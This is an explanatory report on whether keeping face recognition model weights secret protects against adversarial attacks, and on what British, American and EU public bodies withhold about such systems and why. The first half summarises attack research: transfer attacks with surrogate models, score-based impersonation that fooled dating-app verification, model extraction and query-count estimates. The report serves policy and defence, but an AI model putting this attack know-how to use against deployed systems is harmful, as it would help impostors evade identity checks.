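Keeping a model's weights secret can make attacks much harder. In one recent digital test, a specially trained model recognised 89% of people in altered photographs when the attacker lacked its weights, but only 50% when the attacker had them. However, the weights can leak, and attackers can sometimes do nearly as well with a public model.

### What would the key be?

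In the 19th century the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Modern encryption follows this principle. The mathematics of RSA, a method widely used on the internet, is public, and each user keeps only a long number secret. If a thief gets the number, the user generates another and keeps using the same method.

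Face recognition has no exact equivalent. A face is on public view, and its owner can't change it after someone copies it. An operator can easily change the threshold, but an attacker doesn't need to know it. The weights are the remaining candidate, but they are hard to replace. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) took about four days on eight graphics processors to retrain a single research model, not counting preparation. A police force that received new weights would also have to test the system again and recompute its stored templates, because templates from different models aren't comparable.

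Weights also differ from an encryption key in that an attacker can succeed without knowing their exact values. A key with one wrong digit decrypts nothing, but a surrogate model can differ from the target in every weight and still produce patterns that fool the target.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a defence that depends on a secret key, a string of ones and zeros, and assumes that the attacker knows everything else about it. A string of 100 ones and zeros has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to try one by one. But the attacker can estimate which keys are likely and look for an image that works against many of them, and so may not need the exact key.

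Kerckhoffs's principle is advice about design and doesn't require anyone to publish. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which applies it to AI, warns that relying on obscurity is risky and can create a false sense of security. But it accepts obscurity as one protection among several and doesn't call for disclosing every detail. A public body can therefore keep its weights private and still follow the principle, as long as the system would stay acceptably secure if they leaked.

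### When hiding something works

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Peter Swire (2001), a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, asked how far Kerckhoffs's assumption extends beyond ciphers. He gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first intruder but is much less useful once intruders have found it and told their friends. He concludes that secrecy works best when attackers are making their first attempt, learn little from each attempt and don't share what they learn. Attacks on computer systems often meet none of these conditions, because hackers can easily probe a system thousands of times and post the results online.

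Hidden cameras are an exception because an intruder can walk past one many times without discovering it, whereas he discovers a pit when he falls into it.

Swire later added the benefit to defenders. In his 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he sorts disclosures into four types:

| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
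| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

By these tests, secrecy protects a passport gate more than an online identity check. An impostor at the gate risks arrest on every attempt and learns only whether the gate opened, whereas a fraudster at home can try again with another account. Police cameras resemble Swire's hidden cameras even when the police announce them, because a wanted man who walks past unchallenged can't tell why nobody stopped him.

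Anyone with a copy of the model can get round these limits by rehearsing. Suppose an impersonator has 50 designs for a pair of glasses, each with an independent 5% chance of fooling the gate. If he has to choose one blindly, he has a 5% chance of success. If he can first test them all on a perfect copy of the system, he fails only if none of them works, so

chance of success = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Swire's conditions therefore favour withholding the weights and limiting access to scores, because attackers can use either to rehearse an attack. There is much less reason to withhold accuracy figures, since attackers can't use them to rehearse.

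How much disclosure helps defenders depends on who can fix a flaw. Swire thinks public disclosure helps most when a product has many users and nobody can reach them all privately. A supplier of police software has few customers, so a researcher who finds a way to fool the software can tell the supplier and the police without telling everyone else. But Swire counts accountability as a separate benefit of openness, and he argues that government agencies, which face no market pressure, have strong incentives to hide more than is good for society.

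Adam Shostack's security blog praised a draft of the theory but called it "semi-mathematical", since it ranks each factor only as high or low (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure*, 2004). We need experiments to find out how much protection secrecy gives.

### The case for secrecy

The StyleAT experiment gives the best recent figures for faces. Shapira and colleagues digitally changed details such as a person's age, pose or expression slightly in photographs, so that a model would no longer recognise the person. They then retrained two public models to resist such changes. The largest effect of secrecy reported here was in a test on a model called RepVGG. Under the strongest version of an attack called DiffPrivate, the original model recognised 38.0% of people. The retrained model recognised 50.0% when the attacker had its weights and 88.9% when the attacker had only the original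 model's weights. Retraining alone therefore raised recognition by 12 percentage points, and keeping the new weights secret raised it by another 39.

The secret in this test was the new weights. An attacker who knew only that the supplier had retrained its model would still have to train his own version, and the researchers didn't test how well that would work.

Knowing whether a model has been defended may help an attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested transfer attacks on models that classify everyday images. Attackers could do better when their surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended, so hiding whether the target was defended helped the defender. The experiments didn't involve faces, but there is no obvious reason why the effect wouldn't apply to them.

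Secrecy can also delay attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks on software flaws that researchers had disclosed in full spread faster and reached more targets than attacks on flaws they had disclosed in a limited way. But those disclosures described specific weaknesses, which are much more useful to an attacker than a description of a face recognition model.

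How much a delay is worth depends on how long the repair takes. If attackers need time A to develop an attack after the defender learns of a flaw, and the repair takes time R, then

period of exposure = R − A, or zero if A is longer than R

Suppose replacing a model takes six months. If secrecy delays an attack from one month to four, it cuts the exposure from five months to two. If replacing it takes only a week, the delay makes no difference. Face recognition is probably closer to the first case, which is an argument for secrecy. But the delay only helps if somebody knows about the flaw and is working to fix it.

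### How the secret gets out

The supplier's name usually becomes public first, as it has for the Police National Database and for the police forces that have used Corsight's software. Procurement notices may also reveal it, since a contract award normally names the winner.

Knowing the supplier's name can be enough to attack a model if the supplier rents it to the public. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* describes how researchers used similarity scores from Amazon's service to generate pictures of people who looked quite unlike the researchers, sometimes of the other sex, but whom the software matched to them. They put these pictures on dating profiles and then verified the accounts with their live faces. The pictures passed on Bumble and Badoo, which are publicly known to use Amazon's software, and had some success on Tinder, whose supplier is unconfirmed. The researchers never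 needed access to the apps' own systems. They used their real faces for verification, so there was no mask for a presentation attack detector to find.

The attack succeeded much more often with the scores. In one set of tests on Amazon's service, at its default threshold, it succeeded 93.9% of the time with scores for 100 images and 0.01% of the time without them. On another collection of photographs, the rates were 91.5% and 48.0%. An attacker could not get scores this way if a public body bought a private model from a supplier with no rental service.

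Software that runs on a customer's device is harder to keep secret. Barry Fitzgerald, one of the critics Swire (2004) answered in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, argued that anyone who possesses a locked box can eventually learn what is inside. The IOActive consultants who examined a phone's face unlocking app learned how it made its decisions, though this is far less than extracting the weights. A model on a police server is better protected than one in a phone app, but a dishonest employee or an intruder could still copy it. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) gives network intrusion as one reason to assume that attackers know how a detector works. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds side channels, such as the timing of a computer's operations, from which an attacker can infer facts about a model without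 opening its files.

An attacker may not need access to a secret model if a public one is similar enough. Shapira and colleagues tested attacks on seven public face recognition models and divided each attack's success rate on an unfamiliar model by its success rate on the model it was designed for. A ratio of 1 would mean that access to the target's weights added nothing. The ratio for the DiffPrivate attack averaged 0.43 on one collection of photographs and 0.68 on another. For BoundStyle, the team's own attack, it averaged 0.76 and 0.86, so withholding the weights removed only about a seventh to a quarter of its success.

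These ratios may be too pessimistic for commercial systems, because the researchers took their models from one public library. At the strongest settings, people also found it much harder to tell that the altered photograph showed the same person. But the difference between the two attacks shows that how much secrecy helps depends on the attacker's method as well as the defender's model. If someone invents an attack that transfers better, keeping a model secret can become much less useful, even if nothing about the model leaks.

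Finally, an attacker can build his own surrogate by copying the target's behaviour. In this kind of attack, called model extraction, he submits many images to the target T, records its answers and trains a new model S to give the same ones:

choose the weights of S to minimise the average difference between S(x) and T(x)

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that most model-stealing attacks copy what a model does, but some try to work out its architecture. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) reports copies with up to 95.0% of the original's accuracy, even though the original returned only labels. But the task was to recognise emotions, which involves only a few categories, and a model that distinguishes millions of people is much harder to copy.

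A passport gate either opens or stays shut, so each attempt reveals at most one bit of information about the model. 100 attempts would reveal at most 100 bits about a model with millions of weights. The danger comes from services that return scores in bulk. Nobody appears to have published a successful copy of a police or border model made by any of these routes, so although the evidence shows that secrecy can fail, it doesn't show how often that happens.

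### Why researchers tell the attacker everything

A defence that stops one attack may fail against the next, so researchers try to measure the worst case:

robustness = the lowest recognition rate that any permitted attack can cause

Testing one attack gives only an upper limit on this number. In the RepVGG test, the limit was 88.9% when the attacker lacked the new weights and 50.0% when he had them. A better attack might lower it further.

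Researchers adopted this approach after many defences failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten proposed methods of detecting altered inputs. Another team examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and circumvented seven. A third team examined 13 more, published between 2018 and 2020, and found that attackers could break all of them. Most of these defences were for general image classifiers.

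The seven defences had relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient misleading or hard to compute. Standard attacks failed, but the harmful changes still existed, and attackers who understood the method found another way to search for them. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), this shows that testers must let the attacker know how a defence works and adapt to it.

A recent example from outside face recognition is *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), which describes attackers who infer information from a chip's power consumption and a defence that distorts the signal according to a fixed rule. After one attacker's model trained on distorted signals, its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. The researchers called their own defence obfuscation and suggested using a new secret distortion each time. That would bring it closer to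 Kerckhoffs's ideal, in which the method is public and the defender can change the secret.

Google researchers also tested their Gemini models this way. They tried to break each of the models' defences against malicious instructions with attacks adapted to that defence, "to avoid security through obscurity" (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

Kilany and Mahfouz point out that attackers seldom have the full access assumed in the worst case, because developers usually keep their weights private. Jonathon Phillips of NIST told Hutson in 2018, for *Is That Guacamole Actually My Mother?*, that an attack on a single algorithm might not work on a well-designed system in the field. An operator needs to test with limited access to estimate today's risk, and with full access to find out what would happen if the weights leaked.

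### Defences that can be public

The main defence of the recognition model itself is adversarial training, which Shapira and colleagues used. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to recognise the altered faces:

choose the weights to minimise the average over photographs of the worst error that a permitted change can cause

This makes the model less sensitive to those changes, so it can still help when the attacker knows how the model works. But the benefit against such an attacker can be small. When the attacker had the weights, Shapira and colleagues' defence raised RepVGG's recognition rate under the strongest BoundStyle attack from 40.5% to 54.3% on one set of photographs, and from 32.0% to 35.7% on another. The defence didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, though the test used a lenient false match rate of 1%.

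Defences used in other models have had much greater drawbacks. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* tested its impersonation attack on four adversarially trained models and on a certified one, whose developers had proved that sufficiently small changes to an image couldn't alter its decision. The table gives results at a false match rate of one in 1,000, with ranges covering five versions of the attack.

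| Model | Genuine pairs accepted | Attack success using the model's scores | Attack success by transfer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-Arc | 38.9% | 0% | 0.5% to 4.0% |
| PGD-Cos | 28.5% | 0% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| TRADES-Arc | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9% to 12.2% |
| TRADES-Cos | 51.9% | 0% | 0.4% to 2.2% |
| Certified model | 84.0% | 76% to 91% | 12% to 39% |

The first four models resisted the attack well, but no border agency could use them, because they would reject between about half and 87% of genuine travellers. Their training data differed from the certified model's, which may explain some of that inaccuracy. The certified model was more usable, but its guarantee covered only small changes to an existing picture, and this attack generated a new face. The TRADES-Arc result shows why a test must let the attacker change strategy. The attack never succeeded when it used the model's scores, but one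 version that ignored them worked 12.2% of the time.

Limits on attempts can work even when everyone knows them, and for this attack we can estimate how strict they need to be. If a template has d numbers and the attacker obtains scores against k suitably chosen faces, he can typically construct a template whose similarity to the target is about √(k/d). To reach the threshold τ he needs

√(k/d) ≥ τ, or k ≥ dτ²

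If a model represents each face as 512 numbers and uses a match threshold of 0.34, an attacker needs about 60 scores. Doubling the threshold to 0.68 would raise that to about 237. Raising the threshold on an existing model would reject too many genuine users, so the researchers trained a prototype to work with a higher one. The attack matched the target in 2.5% to 15.5% of cases on the prototype, compared with at least 96% on two ordinary models.

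The ICO advises organisations to limit how many queries one person can make, watch for unusually long series of queries and consider whether users need to see confidence values. Returning only a decision is also a basic defence against model copying, according to *Securing AI Systems* (2025). But a police force's limits don't apply to its supplier's other customers. If the supplier rents out the same model, an attacker can collect scores that way, so the force would need to address this in its contract with the supplier.

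The remaining defences operate outside the model, and little published work measures how well they stop an informed attacker. Using cameras that record different kinds of light could force him to find one pattern that fools all of them at once. Replacing an ordinary camera with an infrared one isn't enough, because the patterned glasses fooled infrared systems, but those tests didn't require the glasses to fool both kinds of camera. Taking passport photographs under supervision, which keeps out morphs, would also stop an applicant from submitting a generated face, however much he knew about the software.

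Some evidence supports human review, though it doesn't come from attacks. Phillips and his colleagues found in 2018 that software performed about as well as professional face examiners on difficult comparisons, and that software and experts together did best. Experts in a laboratory have more time than an officer at a busy gate. But the officer can ask a traveller to take off his glasses, and the traveller can't avoid this by knowing the rule in advance.

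## What do public bodies withhold about face recognition, and for what reasons?

British public bodies have refused requests for information about face recognition, arguing that disclosure would help people evade it. But of ten rulings the information regulator made on face recognition requests between 2021 and 2026, only three were decided wholly or partly on that ground, and the public body lost one of those. Most of the others were decided on grounds relating to policy discussions, national security or a supplier's business interests. Much of the withheld material consisted of plans, contracts and legal notices, which nobody could use to calculate an adversarial pattern.

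### What central government has to publish

The UK government's template for describing public-sector algorithms is compulsory only for central government. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), departments must publish a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them, once the tool reaches its pilot stage. One example in the policy is a face recognition model that compares a passport applicant with a photograph on file. If the model worked badly on some faces, it could affect those people's chances of getting a passport. Face recognition that only unlocks an employee's work phone doesn't need a record.

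The Home Office, which is responsible for passports and border control, was among the first departments covered by the rule. The rule doesn't cover police forces, for which the standard is only a recommendation. If immigration officers and police officers used the same live face recognition software, only the Home Office would have to publish a record.

Each record under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* has a short description for the general public and a more detailed one for readers such as journalists and campaign groups. According to the Standard's guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

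A department decides what to leave out by imagining that somebody has requested the complete record under the Freedom of Information Act, and publishes whatever it would have to release. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing, although the government expects this to be rare. In most cases it should just be less specific, for example by giving a broad summary of how the tool works instead of its precise architecture. This advice is sensible for face recognition because knowing a network's exact design helps attackers far more than knowing its general type.

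The policy's sample wording for an exemption fits face recognition less well. It says details of a tool's datasets are withheld because they could give "malicious actors insights on how to evade/game the tool". In *FACESEC*, knowing the training photographs made the attacks only a little more effective. The sample wording concerns an unnamed defence tool and may well be true of it, but a department could copy the wording into a face recognition record without checking whether it applies.

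### Gaming a rule and attacking a model

The official advice on gaming concerns a different kind of tool. The example in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance is a fraud check, where a dishonest applicant who learns what triggers a warning can change his behaviour to avoid it. If a tool flags every claim above £1,000, anyone who knows this can claim £999 without needing technical skill or a copy of the software. Someone who learns how many layers a face recognition model has can't do anything comparable with his face, because he still needs a model to calculate a pattern.

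The nearest equivalent to the £1,000 limit is an operational fact, such as which entrance has a camera. The guidance advises caution mainly about technical design and data, and suggests that information on how a tool fits into the wider decision may still be safe to release. For face recognition, some of that wider information could be more useful to an attacker than the technical summary. A statement that an officer reviews every match is fairly harmless, but a staff manual that lists when nobody reviews them would greatly help an impostor.

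The guidance recommends that bodies discuss with their suppliers which details of the architecture would pose an unnecessary risk of cyber attack if published. It also suggests publishing a team's email address instead of a named person's, which makes it harder to trick an employee into giving away access. That precaution may matter more than it seems, because an intruder who used a stolen password to copy the weights would learn far more than they could from any transparency record.

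*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), joint guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also recognises that people may exploit a system if they know too much about its reasoning. It recommends limiting the detail in an explanation, such as the weight given to each input, but doesn't treat the risk as a general reason to explain nothing. The guidance mainly covers explaining decisions to the people they affect, which corresponds to rung 6 of the disclosure ladder.

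### What police and their suppliers worried about

*Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people from British police organisations and six from companies involved in police technology. The interviews covered algorithmic tools in general and an early version of the transparency standard. The interviewees broadly agreed that transparency was important but disagreed on how much detail to publish. Some wanted to include as much as possible, and others only what was relevant to the general public.

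Security was one of several concerns. The researchers recommended exemptions for sensitive contexts and for "tradecraft", the methods that police use in investigations. Interviewees also worried that the public would misperceive the dangers of police technology and that the records would become an administrative burden. One police interviewee expected forces to apply any exemptions unevenly, as they already did with freedom of information requests. If so, one force could withhold information about its software that another force using the same software had published.

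The interviews took place in early 2022, and the researchers describe the study as exploratory. People who volunteer to discuss transparency may favour it more than their colleagues do, and the sample may not have reflected chief officers' views. Two police projects piloted the standard later that year. One was a tool for assessing domestic abuse risk and the other analysed sexual convictions, so neither tested how a force would describe a face recognition system.

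Other governments disclose different amounts. Zilka and colleagues report that New York City's directory of algorithms gives little more than each tool's name, its purpose and a description of how it works, while Canada requires disclosure of the source code of AI that the government owns. Canada's rule requires extensive disclosure, but source code doesn't include a model's weights. The rule also may not cover a model that a police force rents or buys from a company.

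### How a security refusal has to work

When a British public body refuses a freedom of information request, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner. The body can cite several exemptions, which require different kinds of proof. Section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act covers law enforcement, including the prevention of crime and the operation of immigration controls. It is the natural exemption to cite when arguing that disclosure would help people fool a face recognition system.

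The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) sets out three conditions the body has to meet. The harm it fears must be one the exemption covers. Disclosure must be capable of causing that harm, which must be real and not trivial. The body must also show that the harm would happen or would be likely to happen. If it meets all three conditions, it must still show that the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

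The second condition resembles the comparison researchers make when they attack a model with and without a piece of information. A public body that proves only that people can fool face recognition hasn't shown that disclosure makes any difference.

### The airport notices

The Home Office lost on this point in December 2024. A requester had asked for the government's written notices to airports about using face recognition on passengers boarding domestic flights and flights within the Common Travel Area, which includes Ireland. He later narrowed his request to Gatwick and Manchester.

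Airports where domestic and international passengers share a departure lounge need to check that the person who boards with a boarding pass is the person who entered the lounge with it. Otherwise, a passenger in transit from abroad could swap passes with somebody booked on a domestic flight and leave the destination airport without going through immigration. A system that photographs people as they enter the lounge and compares them with the people who board can catch the swap.

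The Home Office argued that "individuals could seek to modify their actions" if they knew about the control areas and the biometric systems there, and so improve their chances of entering the country unimpeded. The Commissioner agreed that this kind of harm was relevant but did not accept that releasing the notice would cause it. Gatwick's website already mentioned the notice and explained where and when the airport used face recognition. The notice added nothing to this, so releasing it would not have improved anyone's chances.

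Manchester Airport had published less, so the Commissioner considered whether someone could combine its notice with other information to get round the controls. He found no credible evidence that they could. The notice was very general, it revealed no measures that weren't already known at other British airports, and passengers had been going through the process for some time. The Home Office had to release both notices, ten months after the original request.

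The argument that harmless facts may become harmful in combination deserves to be taken seriously for face recognition. For instance, an attacker can use the supplier's name to find a model to rent. But the argument works only if the public body can name the other facts and explain how they could be combined to cause harm, which the Home Office didn't do.

The information the Home Office had tried to withhold was also about where the system is and what it is for, not how the model works. Biometric Update reports that the Gatwick notice requires "biometric systems" to work with a "photo reconciliation system" at the entrance and exit of the shared lounge. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called this the first example of compulsory face recognition in Britain and criticised the Home Office for trying to keep the legal notice secret.

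### Security refusals that succeeded

The Home Office has also relied on section 31 successfully. In January 2024, the ICO's *Home Office* (2024) allowed it to withhold information about its biometrics programme and its Strategic Facial Matching project, partly to protect crime prevention and partly to protect policy development. The department had already released some of what the requester wanted. In May 2026, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld a refusal to release information about "Facial Matching Checks". The exemptions for crime prevention and immigration controls were enough by themselves.

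These decisions show that security can be a lawful reason for withholding information about face recognition. They are weaker evidence that knowledge of a model helps people attack it, because section 31 covers any prejudice to law enforcement. Information about which applications officers check, or how often, could be withheld even if it was useless for designing a mask or pattern to fool the model.

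In another case, a requester asked the Home Office for any action plan on increasing the use of face recognition in policing. The department first refused on policy grounds. When it reviewed the request, it added crime prevention as a ground for withholding some of the material, but it dropped that ground late in the Information Commissioner's investigation. The ICO's *Home Office* decision of 11 March 2024 upheld the refusal on policy grounds. A security exemption in a refusal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that officials judged the risk to be serious.

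### Ten rulings compared

| Date | Public body | Information requested | Ground on which the regulator ruled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Waltham Forest council | Supplier agreement and evaluation of a trial | Commercial interests | Withheld |
| January 2024 | Home Office | Biometrics programme and Strategic Facial Matching | Crime prevention, policy formulation | Partly withheld |
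| February 2024 | Home Office | Policy on face recognition in policing | Policy formulation | Withheld |
| March 2024 | Home Office | Action plan for more police use | Policy formulation | Withheld |
| November 2024 | Kent Police | Information about a named tool | National security | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| November 2024 | Nottinghamshire Police | Information about a named tool | National security | Neither confirmed nor denied |
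| December 2024 | Home Office | Notices to two airports | Immigration controls | Released |
| July 2025 | ICO | Letters to and from the Metropolitan Police about PimEyes | Legal bar on disclosure | Withheld |
| December 2025 | Home Office | Data protection assessments for Strategic Facial Matching | Policy formulation | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Home Office | Facial Matching Checks | Crime prevention, immigration controls | Withheld |

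The public body won nine of the ten cases, but that isn't the success rate of refusals in general, because the Commissioner never sees requests that a body answers in full or that the requester gives up on. Comparing the grounds for refusal is more useful, because some of them let a public body refuse without showing that disclosure would do harm.

### Policy still in the making

Section 35 exempts information that relates to the formulation or development of government policy, so that officials and ministers can discuss options frankly before they decide. A department doesn't have to prove that releasing a particular document would cause damage, but it must still show that the public interest favours withholding it. Section 35 was the only ground for the ICO's February ruling in *Home Office* (2024), on a request for a policy on face recognition in policing.

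The Home Office withheld the data protection impact assessments for Strategic Facial Matching on the same ground. These assessments describe how a project will use personal information, the risks to the people concerned and how the organisation plans to reduce them. On 23 December 2025, the ICO found in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) that the Home Office could withhold all the assessments and that the public interest favoured doing so.

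Nineteen days earlier, the government had published a *Summary* of independent accuracy tests on the algorithm intended for the same project, which named Idemia as the supplier. The Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* page also offers the full reports on the Idemia and Cognitec algorithms. The public could therefore read who made the model and how accurately it worked for different groups, but not the department's own assessments of the project's privacy risks. If the department had wanted to hide the model from attackers, it would have done better to withhold the test reports and publish the assessments with any technical passages removed.

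The Home Office has also published its threshold. Its operating procedure for live face recognition by Immigration Enforcement sets a minimum above 0.64 and cites the National Physical Laboratory's finding of no bias at that level. The department evidently thinks publishing the setting will not make the system too easy to beat.

A policy exemption should weaken with time, which helps anyone who wants the information. Once ministers have settled the policy, there is less private discussion left to protect. A security exemption could last as long as the system does, because attackers might still be able to use the information.

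### National security and silence

Some police forces refuse to say whether they hold information about face recognition tools. In November 2024, the ICO's *Chief Constable Kent Police* (2024) accepted that national security entitled the force to neither confirm nor deny holding information about a particular tool. The ICO's *Chief Constable of Nottinghamshire Police* (2024) reached the same conclusion on the same day. Both forces had also cited law enforcement, but the Commissioner did not need to consider that ground once he had accepted the national security one.

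A police force that wants to hide its use of a tool has to refuse to confirm or deny it, even when it doesn't use the tool. If it refused only when the answer was "yes", every refusal would reveal that it used the tool. This secrecy might help against a suspect who would otherwise change his behaviour, for instance by removing photographs of himself from the internet. But the reason for it has nothing to do with how the model works, and applies equally to robust and fragile models.

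*Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) is an unusual decision because the regulator was judging its own refusal. The request was for letters between the ICO and the Metropolitan Police about PimEyes, a website that searches the internet for pictures of a face. The Commissioner found that the law prohibited their disclosure. Under this kind of prohibition, the Commissioner could not weigh the public interest, so the decision is not evidence of whether release would have been dangerous.

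### Commercial confidentiality

Waltham Forest, a London council, ran a trial of face recognition software from AnyVision. Someone asked for the council's agreement with the company, the data protection assessment and the trial's evaluation report. According to *London Borough of Waltham Forest (Local Government)* (2021), the council replied that it had not carried out a data protection assessment. It withheld the other two documents to protect commercial interests and confidential information. The Commissioner accepted the commercial ground and found that the public interest favoured withholding.

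The request at least established that nobody had made the assessment. The evaluation report is harder to classify. It might have contained measured error rates, which are of little use to an attacker but could have been very useful to a competitor of AnyVision or a council thinking of buying the same product.

The transparency standard is stricter with suppliers. The UK government warns that departments would undermine the policy if they applied the commercial exemption too broadly, and it expects companies that sell tools for decisions about the public to be comfortable with publishing the information a record requires. It advises departments to state this in the invitation to tender. Once a department has signed a contract that makes accuracy figures confidential, it may have to choose between breaking its promise to the supplier and withholding the figures from the public.

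Commercial secrecy can also keep information from the police themselves. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges challenged the force's use of live face recognition. The force's supplier, NEC, regarded the details of its training data as commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a biometrics researcher who gave expert evidence for Bridges, said he couldn't tell whether the software was biased without knowing more about that data.

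The Court of Appeal understood why a manufacturer might not want to reveal such details, but held that this did not excuse the force from its own legal duty to consider whether the software discriminated by race or sex. The force had never satisfied itself that it did not, either directly or through independent checks. The judgment didn't oblige NEC to publish anything, but it meant that a police force could not use a supplier's secrecy as a reason not to look into discrimination.

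Bridges also won because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Under the law, people should be able to find out in broad terms when the police may scan their faces, which limits how much a force can keep secret about its operations. The High Court applied the same principle when it dismissed a case against the Metropolitan Police brought by Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that the judges found the force's policy clear and foreseeable enough, with sufficient safeguards. Thompson and Carlo said they planned to appeal.

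### American refusals

The American equivalent of section 31 is exemption 7(E) of the federal Freedom of Information Act. It protects law enforcement records that would disclose "techniques and procedures" or guidelines for investigations, "if such disclosure could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". The wording leaves unclear whether this condition applies to techniques or only to guidelines. Courts are divided on the question, according to a US Department of Justice guide.

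On the stricter reading of 7(E), an agency withholding a face recognition record has to explain how disclosure might help somebody get round the law. On the looser one, it only has to show that the record would reveal a technique, and a court can uphold the refusal without considering whether an attacker would gain anything. A court that upholds a refusal under 7(E) has therefore not necessarily found that disclosure was risky.

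The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued US Customs and Border Protection under the federal Freedom of Information Act for records of its biometric programme at the border. The parties settled in 2019, so no judge ruled on the agency's reasons for withholding them. EPIC (2019) obtained a report that the technology had not matched people at a "satisfactory" level in a field test of iris and face recognition on pedestrians at the south-west border. This finding wouldn't have helped a traveller make a better disguise, but members of Congress could use it to ask why the programme was going ahead. Two senators called for its suspension.

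New York State has its own public records law, which exempts criminal investigation techniques that aren't routine. The New York Police Department used this exemption in January 2021 to refuse Amnesty International's request for records on the surveillance of Black Lives Matter protests, according to the New York Supreme Court's *Amnesty International USA vs. New York City Police* (2022). Security was one of several reasons the department gave. The brief filed by S.T.O.P., a privacy group that sued alongside Amnesty, also responds to claims about trade secrets, contract awards, confidential sources, continuing investigations and the work involved in finding the records.

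The judge ordered the department to disclose thousands of records of how it had bought and used face recognition, according to Amnesty International. In litigation over its surveillance contracts, an appeals court has also ordered the department to release documents every quarter. According to Biometric Update, Jerome Greco, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, hoped to learn how much the technology cost, how the police were supposed to use it and what privacy protections the contracts contained, none of which would give him a copy of the model.

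Police can also release confidential information by accident. During a two-year legal effort by researchers at Georgetown University, the same police department mistakenly gave them 20 confidential pages about its face recognition system. Biometric Update's *Privacy researcher ordered to return 20 accidentally shared pages* reports that a judge ordered them to return the pages in 2019. Clare Garvie, who had obtained the documents, could still discuss the information but couldn't refer specifically to the document.

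In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), police had used face recognition to find a possible match for a robber, and the search led them to Francisco Arteaga. A New Jersey appeals court ruled that the prosecution had to give his lawyers information about the search and the software, including its error rates, so that they could test how reliable the identification was. A judge can limit who sees such material and what they do with it, so disclosing it to the defence doesn't mean publishing it. A police force that fears attackers can ask for those limits instead of refusing to disclose anything.

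### The European Union's division

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes a similar distinction in its general rules, though it doesn't govern how British public bodies use face recognition in Britain. Suppliers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for identifying people by their faces at a distance, have to prepare technical documentation covering the design and architecture, the training data, the accuracy for particular groups and the measures against cyber attack. Regulators can demand the documentation, and in some circumstances the source code, but the supplier doesn't have to publish either.

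Many high-risk systems must also appear in a public register, but entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Act therefore gives officials access to most of the disclosure ladder, while the public may not even be able to use the register to confirm that a police force has a system. The Metropolitan Police publishes more about its face recognition on its website than the public could learn from the register about a comparable European deployment.

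The Act still requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their results. Where appropriate, suppliers must also take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. These duties apply whether or not anyone outside the company knows how the model works, which is close in spirit to Kerckhoffs's principle. But the Act sets no maximum success rate for an attack and doesn't require testers to have the model's weights. Much will depend on the technical standards that turn the duties into tests.

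These duties were due to apply to biometric systems from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to biometrics, policing and border control.

Even then, the Act's biometric category will exclude systems used only for verification, such as passport gates. So the duty to resist adversarial examples may not apply to some of the systems where impersonation would matter most, and the authorities that buy them will have to require the necessary tests in their contracts.

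## Who needs which information, and can it be given without helping attackers?

British police chiefs knew for more than a year that their national face search was biased before anyone told the data protection regulator. The regulator could have acted on this information, which would not have helped an attacker.

### What the regulator was not told

Police search the Police National Database for faces resembling a suspect's about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary*. The Home Office's own tests in 2022 found more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups, Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The department commissioned independent tests in winter 2023.

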